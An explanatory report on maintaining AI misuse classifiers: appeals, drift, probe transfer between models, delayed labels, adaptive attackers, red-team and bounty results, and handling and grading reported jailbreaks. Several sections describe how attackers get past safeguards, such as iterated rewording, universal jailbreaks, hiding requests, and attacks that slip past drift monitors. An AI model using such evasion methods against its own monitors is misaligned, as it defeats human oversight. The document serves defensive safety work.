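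Some evidence suggests that this works for individuals. The blogger George Liu, in *OpenAI Trusted Access For Cyber's GPT-5.6 Daybreak-Blue Defensive Cyber Security Model*, recalls having to join the programme because OpenAI's models were blocking security work. But OpenAI warns approved users that it may still refuse or reroute their requests. On Astra, for example, Blue users keep the standard safeguards and need Red for fewer refusals. Cisco Talos had a similar experience in Anthropic's programme for security professionals.

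Verification also burdens honest people. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must go through a government ID check and bank-style identity checks. They also need a paid plan and a physical security key. OpenAI does not approve anyone the check shows to be under 18, and the programme is unavailable in some regions. If verification fails, customer support cannot change the result or explain the checks behind it.

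People who don't belong to an institution may have even fewer options. An independent security researcher can apply for Daybreak Blue, but OpenAI's equivalent programme for biology is for researchers at approved organisations. An amateur or a scientist between jobs could have a good reason for asking a question but be unable to prove it.

The security key is there because relaxed safeguards make an account worth stealing. A thief who takes over a verified account can get answers that an ordinary account would not provide. But a user who has lost every way to sign in needs a saved recovery key and must then wait 48 hours, which is a long time during a break-in. OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to meet the new requirements, a month later than the date in the email that Liu received.

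The verification system can also fail. OpenAI removed some individual users' Daybreak Blue access because of what it called a technical issue in its verification process. It apologised, but affected users had to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026) reports that some users whose accounts were falsely flagged sometimes could not complete the verification meant to help them.

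On balance, verified access seems worthwhile for security work, where many legitimate users regularly need help that would be dangerous to give to others. It is a poor remedy when a classifier wrongly flags anyone else. A person editing web pages, for example, should be able to get the error corrected without having to buy a security key and hand over a passport.

### Making appeals useful

OpenAI lets users report a bad response with a thumbs-down button, but this does not immediately lift checks on an account. People who are repeatedly blocked by mistake can write to customer support. Businesses that have lost access to a model can also ask support to restore it before the seven-day restriction ends, though such an appeal is of little use unless support decides it within those seven days.

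A detailed appeal can also help the developer find out why the classifier went wrong. OpenAI asks for the exact message, the model, the time, the request's identifier and a short description of the task with sensitive details removed. The developer should link this information to the classifier's version, its score, the threshold and the rule it applied, so that an engineer can search for other flags with the same cause.

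The share of appeals that succeed can mislead as a measure of a classifier's accuracy because it depends partly on who appeals. Suppose that 100 of the invented company's 5,000 false alarms lead to an appeal each day, along with five of its 95 correct flags. If reviewers decide every case correctly, 95% of the appeals succeed. But about 98% of all flags are mistaken, and 4,900 of the false alarms are never appealed. If more attackers appealed, the success rate would fall without any change in the classifier.

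To measure precision, the company needs reviewers to read a random sample of flags, including those that nobody appealed. A sample of 400 would take about 33 hours and contain seven or eight harmful exchanges on average. That is too few for a precise estimate, but enough to notice if almost everything the classifier flags is harmless. Reviewers should also confirm each appeal before the company uses it to retrain the classifier, or attackers could train the classifier to accept harmful requests by repeatedly appealing correct flags.

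Appeals are probably most useful as an early warning. If the company usually gets 100 a day and suddenly gets 600, something has likely changed in the classifier or the software around it. This works only when users know what happened to their requests. During OpenAI's February fault, a user who wasn't told about the switch to GPT-5.2 might have complained that Codex was slow, and the complaint could easily have gone to the wrong team.

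## Keeping a safeguard accurate as traffic and models change

A jump in appeals can alert a company to a sudden fault, but a safeguard can also get worse without anyone complaining. Drift is a change over time in the traffic, the attacks, the policy or the protected model that makes a safeguard less accurate. The invented company's classifier catches 95 of the 100 harmful exchanges each day and wrongly flags about 5,000 harmless ones. All of these figures can change even if nobody changes the classifier.

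### Four kinds of drift

The first kind is a change in the traffic. Suppose the company launches a coding tool, and specialists such as security engineers go from 1% of its users to 2%. The classifier wrongly flags 4% of specialists' exchanges, so false alarms rise from 5,000 to about 9,000 a day. Harmful requests change too, which is why the jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues tested missed more and more jailbreaks over nine months.

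The share of exchanges that are harmful can also change. If harmful exchanges became ten times as common, the classifier would catch 950 a day at the same recall, and its precision would rise from 1.9% to 16%. The classifier would be working as well as before, but 50 harmful exchanges a day would get through instead of five.

When the company changes its policy, the correct label for the same text can change. Suppose the company used to let its model write working attacks on published software flaws and now forbids it. The classifier still applies the old policy, and it would still score 95% on the old test set because the labels are also old. The company has to relabel the affected examples before it can retrain the classifier or trust its tests. A model that reads a written policy, such as OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, needs only the new text, although the company should still test how well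 the model applies it.

Finally, the developer can replace the protected model. A separate classifier that reads only requests still gets the same text, but one that reads answers may have to handle a new style. The change affects an activation probe most, because the probe reads the internal state of one particular model.

### Why a new model can break a probe

Bakker and Louizos (2026) explain in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* that a probe's rule is written in terms of one model's activations. Suppose a model represents each request with two numbers, and the probe computes three times the first minus the second. A harmful request that produces (2, 0) scores 6, and the probe flags it. A new model might hold the same information in the opposite order, as (0, 2), so the request would score −2 and pass. If the new model produces a longer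 list of numbers, the old probe can't run at all.

It is less clear how much damage an ordinary update does. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers the model computes for each text. They then added random noise to imitate an update. A small amount reduced the AUC from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so a company that tracked confidence might not have noticed the failure. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that developers should retrain such classifiers at every model update.

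The paper also cautions that real updates may not resemble the noise it used. It describes the harmful amount of noise as turning an embedding by about one degree, but its formula adds separate noise to each of the embedding's roughly 900 numbers, which would turn it by about 30 degrees.

Real updates did much less harm in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026). The study trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, then ran them unchanged on a chat model and a reasoning model that succeeded each one. The direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC changed by no more than 0.027 on the main test set. This is probably because an update moves similar prompts together, whereas random noise scatters them.

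The thresholds transferred less well than the rankings. If an update adds 1 to every score, the order of the prompts and the AUC stay the same, but more of the harmless prompts score above the old threshold. The same probes with the same threshold flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models.

Where a probe reads may also affect how well it works after the model changes. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for authorship before and after the later stages of training. Probes that read the text itself worked almost as well afterward, but those that read the point where the model forms its answer did less well.

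Moving a probe to an unrelated model requires some kind of translation between the two models. Bakker and Louizos describe each text by its distance from a fixed set of example texts, so that the same probe can work on different models. On average, their probes kept at least 85% of their above-chance accuracy, but some failed even though the new model still contained the relevant information. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) used 600 unlabelled sentences to match one model's activations to another's. Their probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their above-chance accuracy on several tasks but did poorly on long documents with hidden instructions.

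Alpman and Altun think retraining takes few resources and is usually preferable when the developer still has the labelled texts, so it makes sense to keep the texts as well as the old model's activations. Before switching models, the developer can run the texts through the new model, train a new probe on its activations, and set the threshold using the developer's own harmless traffic.

### Late labels in card fraud

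Other kinds of drift require new examples with correct labels, which can take a long time to arrive. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024), a study of fraud detection, distinguishes labels that arrive immediately, after a limited delay, or after an indefinite one. In online shopping, the label is often a chargeback, where the bank returns the money after a customer disputes a payment. Customers may take weeks to notice fraud, and *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) points out that models therefore cannot learn the newest patterns. With AI misuse, the delay is often indefinite because someone who wanted a harmful answer has no reason to report it.

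*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2018) models how a real fraud team gets its labels. Investigators call the holders of the most suspicious cards and label their recent payments within a day or so. Other labels come from customers' disputes, and the bank assumes a payment is genuine if nobody disputes it within a set period.

The study used two sets of European online payments, one with 21.8 million payments from 2013 and 2014 and one with 54.8 million from 2014 and 2015. About 0.2% were fraudulent. The researchers assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that all other labels arrived after seven days. They trained one classifier on 15 days of investigators' labels and another on eight days of late labels, then averaged the two scores:

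final score = 0.5 × score from investigators' labels + 0.5 × score from late labels

They retrained both every day and measured how many of the 100 cards chosen for checking had really been used for fraud.

| Labels used for training | Fraudulent cards among those checked, 2013–14 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Late labels only | 21% | 25% |
| Both kinds in one training set | 22% | 25% |
| Investigators' labels only | 32% | 32% |
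| A classifier for each kind, scores averaged | 35% | 37% |
| Every label immediately, which is impossible in practice | 25% | 30% |

Combining both kinds of label in one training set barely helped, because labels from ordinary payments vastly outnumbered the few from investigators. Training on each kind separately worked even better than having every label immediately. Investigators label the most suspicious payments, which are the hardest to rank correctly. However, the classifier trained only on their labels was the worst at ranking all payments.

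In another test, the late labels took 15 days to arrive. In the larger dataset, a classifier that the researchers never updated found fraud on 23% of the checked cards, and one retrained daily on late labels found it on 24%. The combined system found it on 38%. Daily retraining therefore helped little without recent labels.

For the invented company, the closest equivalent to investigators' labels is reviewers' decisions on flagged exchanges. The company should not copy the bank's assumption that undisputed cases are genuine. If it did, the five harmful exchanges missed each day would enter the training data labelled as harmless. That is about 150 a month, compared with 2,850 harmful exchanges labelled correctly. Only 5% of the harmful examples would be mislabelled, but training on them would lead the classifier to keep missing the same kinds of harm.

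Reviewers' labels also cover only what the classifier already flags. One remedy is active learning, in which people label the cases the classifier would learn most from. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) adds this to the two-classifier design. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues doubt that active learning is practical, because investigators would ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine, and each such check leaves a riskier payment unchecked. An AI developer could avoid that conflict by reserving a fixed part of its reviewers' time for unflagged exchanges.

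### What the company cannot learn from blocked requests

The classifier in the card study scored payments that the bank had already authorised, so customers could later report the frauds it missed. An earlier set of rules blocked some payments outright, which left no charge to dispute. Suppose a rule blocks 1,000 payments a day, half of them fraudulent. If fraudsters moved on and the fraudulent share fell to a tenth, the bank would be blocking 900 legitimate payments a day and couldn't tell from its fraud figures.

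If the bank lets through a random 2% of the payments it would otherwise block, that is 20 a day, or 600 a month, enough to estimate a 50% fraud share to within about four percentage points. When it retrains the classifier, it can count each payment it let through 50 times to represent the ones it blocked. If half are frauds of $100 each, letting them through costs about $1,000 a day.

If the invented company let through a random 2% of its flagged exchanges, it would answer about two harmful requests a day, or nearly 700 a year, which is far too many when the requests concern weapons.

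The company has one advantage over the bank, because it can still read a blocked request. It can even let the model finish answering on an isolated computer and show the answer only to an expert. But it cannot find out what the user would have asked next.

Harmful exchanges that the classifier lets through are harder to find. The safest way to look for this kind of failure is to use test requests whose correct label the company already knows. Staff send them through the same software as ordinary traffic, from marked accounts whose answers never leave the company, and can see any miss the same day.

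Experts who review real exchanges can find problems that the test writers did not think of. Harmful exchanges that the classifier misses are too rare to find in a random sample, so the experts should read the exchanges that scored just below the threshold. If the 1,000 exchanges closest to the threshold included two of the day's five misses, the experts would find one miss per 500 exchanges, which would take about 42 hours at five minutes per exchange. They would still overlook any harmful exchange that the classifier had scored as clearly harmless.

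A delayed audit can find some of the misuse that a safeguard missed. The company keeps its logs for a limited period, perhaps 90 days, and checks them again when it has a better classifier or learns of a new jailbreak. The audit comes too late to stop the original answer, but it gives the company new training examples and may help it find other exchanges from the same account. It cannot cover customers whose data the company has agreed not to keep.

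### What the daily numbers can show

A company might try to detect falling recall by tracking its daily number of flags. Large changes in traffic are easy to see in this count. If 5,000 flags a day arrive independently, chance typically moves the total by about 71, the square root of 5,000. A 5% change is 250 flags, about 3.5 times as much, so it should stand out within a day.

Real flags are less regular. If they usually came in groups of four from the same user, the typical variation would double to about 141, and a change of 250 would be less unusual. Weekends and holidays also affect traffic, so a better comparison is with the flag rate on the same weekday in earlier weeks.

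A fall in recall hardly affects the total number of flags, for the same reason that a shadow run cannot measure recall. If recall dropped from 95% to 85%, the classifier would catch ten fewer harmful exchanges a day, which would reduce the number of flags by 0.2%. Even if nothing else changed, the company would need about 15 months of data for that difference to reach three times the typical chance variation.

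Planted tests are much more informative. With 200 tests and a true recall of 95%, the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 200) ≈ 0.03

The estimate is accurate to within about three percentage points, 19 times out of 20. Getting within one point would take about 1,800 tests.

The result applies only to the kinds of harm that the company plants. If a new kind makes up a tenth of real attacks and the classifier misses all of it, tests that don't include it would still show 95% recall, but the true recall would be about 86%. Results for each kind are also rough. If the classifier catches 19 of 20 test attacks of one kind, its true recall on that kind could be as low as 75%.

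Tests also go out of date. The company should regularly replace some of them and keep all of them out of the training data. Otherwise, recall on the tests may rise while recall on real attacks falls.

### Statistical alarms for drift

Another approach is to watch the classifier's scores for unusual patterns, which needs no labels. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested this with four safety classifiers. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier set of the same size, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

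D = the largest value, over all scores x, of |share of recent scores up to x − share of earlier scores up to x|

For example, if 90% of the earlier scores were 0.2 or lower but only 60% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.3. To set the alarm level, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of unchanged traffic and chose a value that D exceeded in very few of them.

Each of the 800 main test runs had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a different kind. The new prompts included jailbreaks, reworded harmful requests and text in Singlish, a form of English spoken in Singapore. In 86.8% of the runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. With the 100-score window, the alarm came about 40 prompts after the change on average. The other runs failed because of false alarms, not missed changes.

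The test was easy in one important respect, because the traffic went from entirely harmless to mostly harmful. Leong cautions that the results measure a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. In one of the five sets of new prompts, the software had cut two-thirds of the texts so short that only harmless material remained, and the monitor still raised alarms. An alarm therefore shows that the traffic looks different, but not necessarily that it is more dangerous.

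In a simulation, the monitor reliably detected a change only when it affected about 20% of the traffic. For the invented company, that would be two million exchanges a day, when only 100 a day are harmful. A slower method that adds up small differences over time detected a change in 4% of the traffic, which is still 400,000 exchanges. In 38 of 40 runs, the monitor also missed the change caused by a small set of attacks designed to get past one of the classifiers, because the classifier gave most of those prompts the same low scores as harmless ones.

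The share of streams with a false alarm also rose, from 4.3% to 23.4%, on a mixture of harmless conversations, code and creative writing. Resetting the alarm level using that mixture lowered the share to 2.6%, so a company should set the level using its own varied traffic.

Leong also tried to make the classifiers adapt automatically after an alarm. The method, conformal prediction, lets a classifier give both labels when its confidence is low. It uses old labelled examples to set the confidence threshold so that the output should include the correct label about 90% of the time. After an alarm, the system gives more weight to the old examples that most resemble the new traffic.

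For three of the four classifiers, this weighting failed without warning. The system distinguished old examples from new ones so easily that it gave every old example the same minimum weight, which left it with no useful information about the new traffic. On a collection of real jailbreaks, the classifier Llama Guard included the correct label about 54% of the time, and the adaptation raised this by only two percentage points.

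Reducing each text's embedding to 32 numbers raised the figure to 88.5%, but Leong tested this on only one kind of change. The study also did not measure how often the classifiers gave both labels. A classifier that always gave both would always include the correct one, but it would be useless for deciding what to block. For now, a drift alarm justifies having someone look at the traffic, but not changing the classifier automatically.

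### When to check and when to retrain

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues distinguish between retraining whenever new labels arrive, which suits gradual change, and retraining when a test detects a change, which suits sudden ones. A safeguard faces both, so the invented company could combine regular checks with others tied to particular events:

| When | Check | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | Flag rate and scores for each product, compared with the same weekday in earlier weeks | If the flag rate changes by 5% two days in a row, find the cause |
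| Every week | 200 planted tests | If the classifier catches 180 or fewer, examine the misses and retrain |
| Every month | 400 random flags, and a sample of exchanges just below the threshold | If one group's share of false alarms rises by ten percentage points, collect its harmless requests and retrain |
| Every three months | Stored exchanges, using the newest classifier | If a new kind of harm appears, add it to the tests and retrain |
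| Before a new policy takes effect | Tests with updated labels | If the classifier misses the newly forbidden requests or flags newly permitted ones, retrain |
| Before a new model goes live | Recall, false alarms and long inputs, followed by a shadow run | Retrain every probe and reset its threshold |

The limit of 180 is a compromise between false alarms and missed drops in recall. If recall stayed at 95%, chance would produce a result that low about once in seven years of weekly tests. If recall fell to 85%, the company would have about a 98% chance of noticing in the first week. If it fell to 90%, the chance would be only about even, so the company should also look at several weeks together. The daily 5% limit works only for large products. With 50 flags a day, chance typically moves the count by 14%, so a weekly comparison makes more sense.

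Some alarms require a response other than retraining. If attacks become more common but recall is steady, the company may need a new threshold or more reviewers. If a programming error has stopped some exchanges from reaching the classifier, retraining would waste time while the error continued.

A retrained classifier can also be worse than the one it replaces. It should pass the same tests and a shadow run before it blocks anyone, and the company should keep the old version ready in case it needs to switch back. Daily retraining, as in the card study, would probably be a mistake here, because reviewers find too few new harmful exchanges in a day for the classifier to learn much.

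## Responding to attackers who adapt

Regular retraining helps a safeguard keep up with changes that would have happened anyway. But attackers also adapt to the safeguard itself, since someone whose request is blocked can try a different one. A classifier that adjusts well to ordinary drift may therefore still fail against an attacker who is studying it.

### Why a fixed test overstates protection

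The invented company's classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests in its test set, and each of those requests gets one try. A real attacker can reword a blocked request and send it again. If each new version had an independent 5% chance of getting through, then:

chance of at least one success in n tries = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

The attacker would have about a 51% chance of success after 14 tries and 95% after 60.

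Real attempts are not independent, because small variations on a blocked request tend to get similar scores. A careless attacker will therefore do worse than the formula suggests, but a careful one will do better by working out what the classifier responds to. Once some method works, the attacker can reuse it or post it online, and the classifier's recall on those requests falls close to zero even though its recall on the test set is still 95%.

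*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) measured how well a spam filter works when senders adapt to it. The filter initially missed 94 of 481 spam messages. When a simulated sender could add harmless words to the messages, it missed all 481. It still blocked only two of the 2,412 legitimate messages, so its false alarm rate would not have revealed the failure.

### A game in which both sides pay

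Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The classifier's owner is penalized for wrong decisions and sometimes has to pay for information, such as a background check. The adversary gains when a bad message gets through but is penalized for every change made to disguise it.

The filter in the experiment adds up a score for each word:

word score = ln(frequency in spam / frequency in legitimate mail)

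The filter blocks a message if its total score is above a threshold. The sender looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the score below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than delivery is worth. Suppose a message scores 5 points above the threshold and the sender knows several words that each lower the score by 2. Adding three of them gets the message through. In the experiment, each added word cost the sender 1 and a delivered message was worth 20, so disguising a message was usually worthwhile.

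The classifier can reply by asking which original messages the sender might have turned into the one it has received:

P(message | spam) = sum of P(original | spam) over every original that the sender would turn into this message

A message that ends up just below the threshold thanks to a few very innocent words is now suspicious, because a disguised message would look exactly like that. The new filter recovered most of what the old one had lost:

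| How the sender disguised the spam | Missed by the ordinary filter | Missed by the new filter |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 of 481 | not tested |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, with a cost for each letter | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

These results are the best case for the defender. The new filter was built with exact knowledge of the sender's costs and method, while the sender assumed that the filter had not changed. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that neither side would know so much in practice.

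They also let the game continue for several rounds, and the version with added words never settled. The filter learned to treat the sender's added words as signs of spam, so the sender switched to others. Once the first set stopped appearing in spam, the filter began to treat those words as signs of legitimate mail again, so the sender could reuse them. The researchers concluded that such classifiers would always need regular human intervention.

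The model's most useful lesson for a safeguard is that a defender can raise the cost of evasion as well as improve accuracy. If a disguise costs 21 and delivery is worth 20, the sender gives up, even though the disguise would have worked. A defender can also push attackers towards methods that cost them more. *Adversarial classification* (2018), a later paper on the same problem, gives the example of fraudsters who learn that one huge payment attracts attention and start making smaller ones more often. Each additional payment takes work and gives the bank another chance to detect the fraud.

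### Lessons from Facebook and Gmail

*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes how Facebook put similar ideas into practice. By March 2011, its system was making 25 billion checks a day. The engineers divided each contest with an attacker into four phases. In "Attack", the defenders haven't noticed the attack yet. In "Detect", they know about it and are preparing a response. In "Defense", the response is working and the attacker hasn't realised. In "Mutate", the attacker is looking for a way around the response. The defender tries to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the last two.

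Speed mattered more to Facebook than it does in most machine learning. In one phishing attack, messages tricked people into revealing their passwords, and each stolen account then sent more messages. The system didn't detect the attack until the eighth hour. Stein and colleagues argue that a 2% false-positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, is better than a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. They designed the system so that engineers could add new rules and models without restarting it.

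Facebook hid its responses to lengthen the later phases. A suspected phisher could still see the messages sent from the account, but the intended victims could not. An AI developer can't easily copy this, because the attacker is also the one who reads the model's answer. The closest equivalent is secretly switching the user to a weaker model, which has the drawbacks that OpenAI's customers complained about in February 2026. The developer can also wait before closing an account, so that the attacker can't tell which request led to the closure.

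Facebook relied heavily on users' reports of spam, but attackers could file false reports, so the company gave each reporter a reputation and limited how often people could report. Stein and colleagues give few measurements of how much either step helped, so their paper is better evidence of how a large defence operates than of which parts work.

Email providers apply the same idea to senders. A provider can record how much mail from an address or domain its users open, delete or report. A spammer can rewrite a message in seconds, but building a good record takes weeks of sending mail that people want. Reputation also gives attackers a reason to steal accounts. Facebook found that attackers valued hijacked accounts more than fake ones, because hijacked accounts already had other people's trust.

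Gmail has also made simple text disguises less effective. Spammers swap letters for similar-looking symbols, insert invisible characters and pad messages with harmless keywords. Google (2023) replaced the part of Gmail's spam classifier that turns text into numbers with RETVec, which is designed to handle altered spelling in any language. The company reports that this improved the spam detection rate by 38%, lowered the false-positive rate by 19.4% and cut the classifier's use of Google's specialised AI chips by 83%.

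These are large gains for one change, especially since better detection usually means more false alarms or more computing. But Google gives only relative figures. If recall rose by 38% of its previous value, the old classifier caught at most about 72% of the spam in the comparison. Google also does not report how the figures changed after spammers had time to respond. RETVec should hold up better than a list of forbidden spellings, because it removes the benefit of a whole type of disguise, but a spammer can still write a different message.

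### Signals that are expensive to fake

Engineers normally choose a classifier's inputs by how much they improve its accuracy, but Stein and colleagues also considered how hard each would be for an attacker to change. Phishers had got past Facebook's text filters by adding punctuation and images, which took almost no effort. When Facebook started using the IP addresses that the messages came from, the attackers had to send them through networks of hijacked computers. They eventually did, which made the signal less useful, but every attack now took more resources. *Deep Entity Classification*, which describes a later Facebook system for finding abusive accounts, also lists inputs that resist manipulation as a basic requirement.

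Attackers can find easy ways to fake a signal that looks hard to fake. Facebook sometimes asked suspicious accounts to solve a puzzle that only a person could solve. A malicious program called Koobface showed the puzzle to the owner of an infected computer, warned that the machine would shut down unless they solved it, and sent the answer back to Facebook. Koobface solved the puzzles about as often as real people did.

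An attacker can reword a request more easily than they can replace a payment method, an established account or a verified identity. Suppose an attacker needs 198,000 attempts to find a serious weakness, and the company closes any account after 100 suspicious requests. The attacker would need 1,980 accounts, which would cost about $20,000 at $10 each or nearly $200,000 at $100 each. An attacker who could practise on another model with similar safeguards would spend much less.

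The harmful information itself may be the hardest thing to disguise, because the attacker needs to get it back in usable form. Anthropic tested two methods of hiding a request and its answer by having Claude Opus 4 answer difficult science questions with each. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one method and to 32.3% with the other. Since the drop depended so much on the method, attackers may find others that reduce accuracy less.

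Some jailbreaks may already work without reducing a model's skill at computer attacks. According to Penligent, a security company, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes universal jailbreaks that appeared to preserve the model's performance on public tests of offensive security.

### What the red-teaming rates show

Anthropic has tested four versions of its Constitutional Classifiers by paying outsiders to attack them. The attackers had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic counted an attack as a high-risk weakness if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

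| Design | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production version, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

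The production version's rate is about a quarter of the earliest design's, but that rate is based on a single event. The last column gives the range of true rates that fit each count reasonably well, assuming the weaknesses are independent. For the production version, that range includes 0.019, the earliest design's rate.

If the production version were no better than the earliest design, red-teamers would have found 3.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. If they had made 300,000 attempts and still found only one, the top of the interval would have dropped just below 0.019.

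The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs taken together. Red-teamers found eight weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, or 0.008 per thousand. If all four designs had been equally weak, a difference this large in favour of the newer ones would occur by chance only about one time in 20. All three check the answer together with the request, so that change probably helped. The figures cannot show whether adding the probe made the system more secure.

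Attempts are also an awkward unit for measuring how often red-teamers find weaknesses. The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version, averaging one attempt every 32 seconds, so many attempts were probably small variations or scripted. If red-teamers automate more of their work, the number of attempts rises and the rate of weaknesses per attempt can fall, even if the safeguard stays the same.

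Anthropic also changed the rules between rounds. For the two later designs, it replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers sample questions with the marking criteria, and stopped counting their attempts toward a fixed limit. These changes should have made the attackers more effective, so the figures may understate the improvement. The protected model changed too, though Anthropic thinks this mattered little in its comparison of the first two designs.

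The time taken to find a weakness needs similarly careful interpretation. The only weakness found in the production version took 30 hours to find, which Anthropic notes is longer than any other design lasted before its first. But the earliest of 13 discoveries will usually come sooner than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally strong.

Nobody got the production version to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model. That is encouraging, but the cascade had also passed this test in the bounty programme, and expert red-teamers outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

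The size of the reward may explain part of the difference. Anthropic's largest payment was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the round. One $35,000 payment spread over 1,736 hours is about $20 an hour, not counting any smaller payments for partial success. Some of the people best able to break the system could earn much more elsewhere. A bounty is still a cheap way to get many people with different ideas to try, and it gives someone who finds a weakness a reason to report it.

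### How long it takes experts to break a safeguard

The AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed ten minutes to get past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, using an already public method. The second model took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method.

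Safeguards have improved, but unevenly. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute's red team, describes a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about ten minutes on other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and five hours to break. More capable models were only slightly harder to attack, and Davies attributes most of the progress to companies' investment in safeguards such as separate classifiers.

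In its 2026 tests, the institute still found ways around safeguards against computer attacks within hours. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks for agents. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. Penligent reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and dealt with the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

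The hours the institute's testers spend are a poor estimate of how long a criminal would need. The testers are specialists, and developers sometimes give them extensive help. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI provided prototypes, internal policies and the written reasoning of its monitoring models, and switched off some protections so that testers could attack the others separately. An outsider would have none of this help, but would need no expertise once somebody had published a working method. Automation may also reduce the effort. In February 2026, UK AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

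The figures of seven hours at the institute and 30 hours in Anthropic's programme are most useful for comparing versions of a safeguard tested by the same people under the same rules. They do not mean that one system is four times as strong as another.

### From a report to a patch

Testers keep finding new jailbreaks, so a developer needs a routine for handling them. Suppose a researcher sends the hypothetical company a method that gets past its classifier.

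To receive reports, the company needs a private channel that someone checks every day. Anthropic takes reports about Claude Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes. Each report needs the same details as an appeal, plus an account of how the researcher found the method. Anthropic asked its red-teamers how long their attacks had taken to develop, which gives some idea of how soon someone else might find the same attack.

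Staff reproduce the attack on the current system, using several harmful questions and trying each one several times. A method that worked once in 50 tries on one question is much less worrying than one that works every time on every question. An expert should also check that the answers are correct, because a model can give a confident but useless answer. Reproducing the attack also shows whether the classifier failed. Anthropic found that faults in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks, and retraining the classifier would not fix those.

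The company should grade each new attack. It can then use the grade to decide whether to wake its engineers that night or include the fix in next month's retraining, and whether to temporarily restrict the affected ability.

A narrow rule may stop the reported version of an attack within hours. Retraining the classifier on many variations takes longer but should also stop similar attacks. Testing the classifier on variations kept out of the training data will show whether it has learned more than the one example.

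The company should test patches for new false alarms, because a rushed patch can block a lot of legitimate work. If a patch flags 20 of 100,000 recent harmless exchanges, it will add about 2,000 false alarms a day to the existing 5,000. Even if it flags none, its false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.003%, or 300 a day. The company should again test specialists' requests separately.

A severe weakness may justify releasing a fix without most of the usual shadow run, provided that the company can quickly undo the change. The company should then search its stored logs for the attack method and add the attack to a permanent set of tests, because a later update could reopen the gap. OpenAI ran tests of this kind on GPT-6 Astra, combining jailbreaks from earlier rounds with new automated attacks.

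After patching the flaw, the company should ask the researcher to repeat the attack before it closes the case. Someone who has spent 30 hours on a method will often know at once which small change would get past the patch.

### Grading a jailbreak

Developers have had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. In 2026, after a reported bypass of Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with computer attacks. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level should be several times as serious as the one below it. The grade depends on four scores:

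- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The highest score is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same method works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the method into a working attack.
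- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the method. A public method gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept secret, gets zero.

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level. Anthropic can raise this level but cannot lower it. It may raise the level, for example, if no quick fix exists or if the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, the grade is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores.

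Anthropic illustrates this last rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had led a model to find the flaw before anyone else could. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

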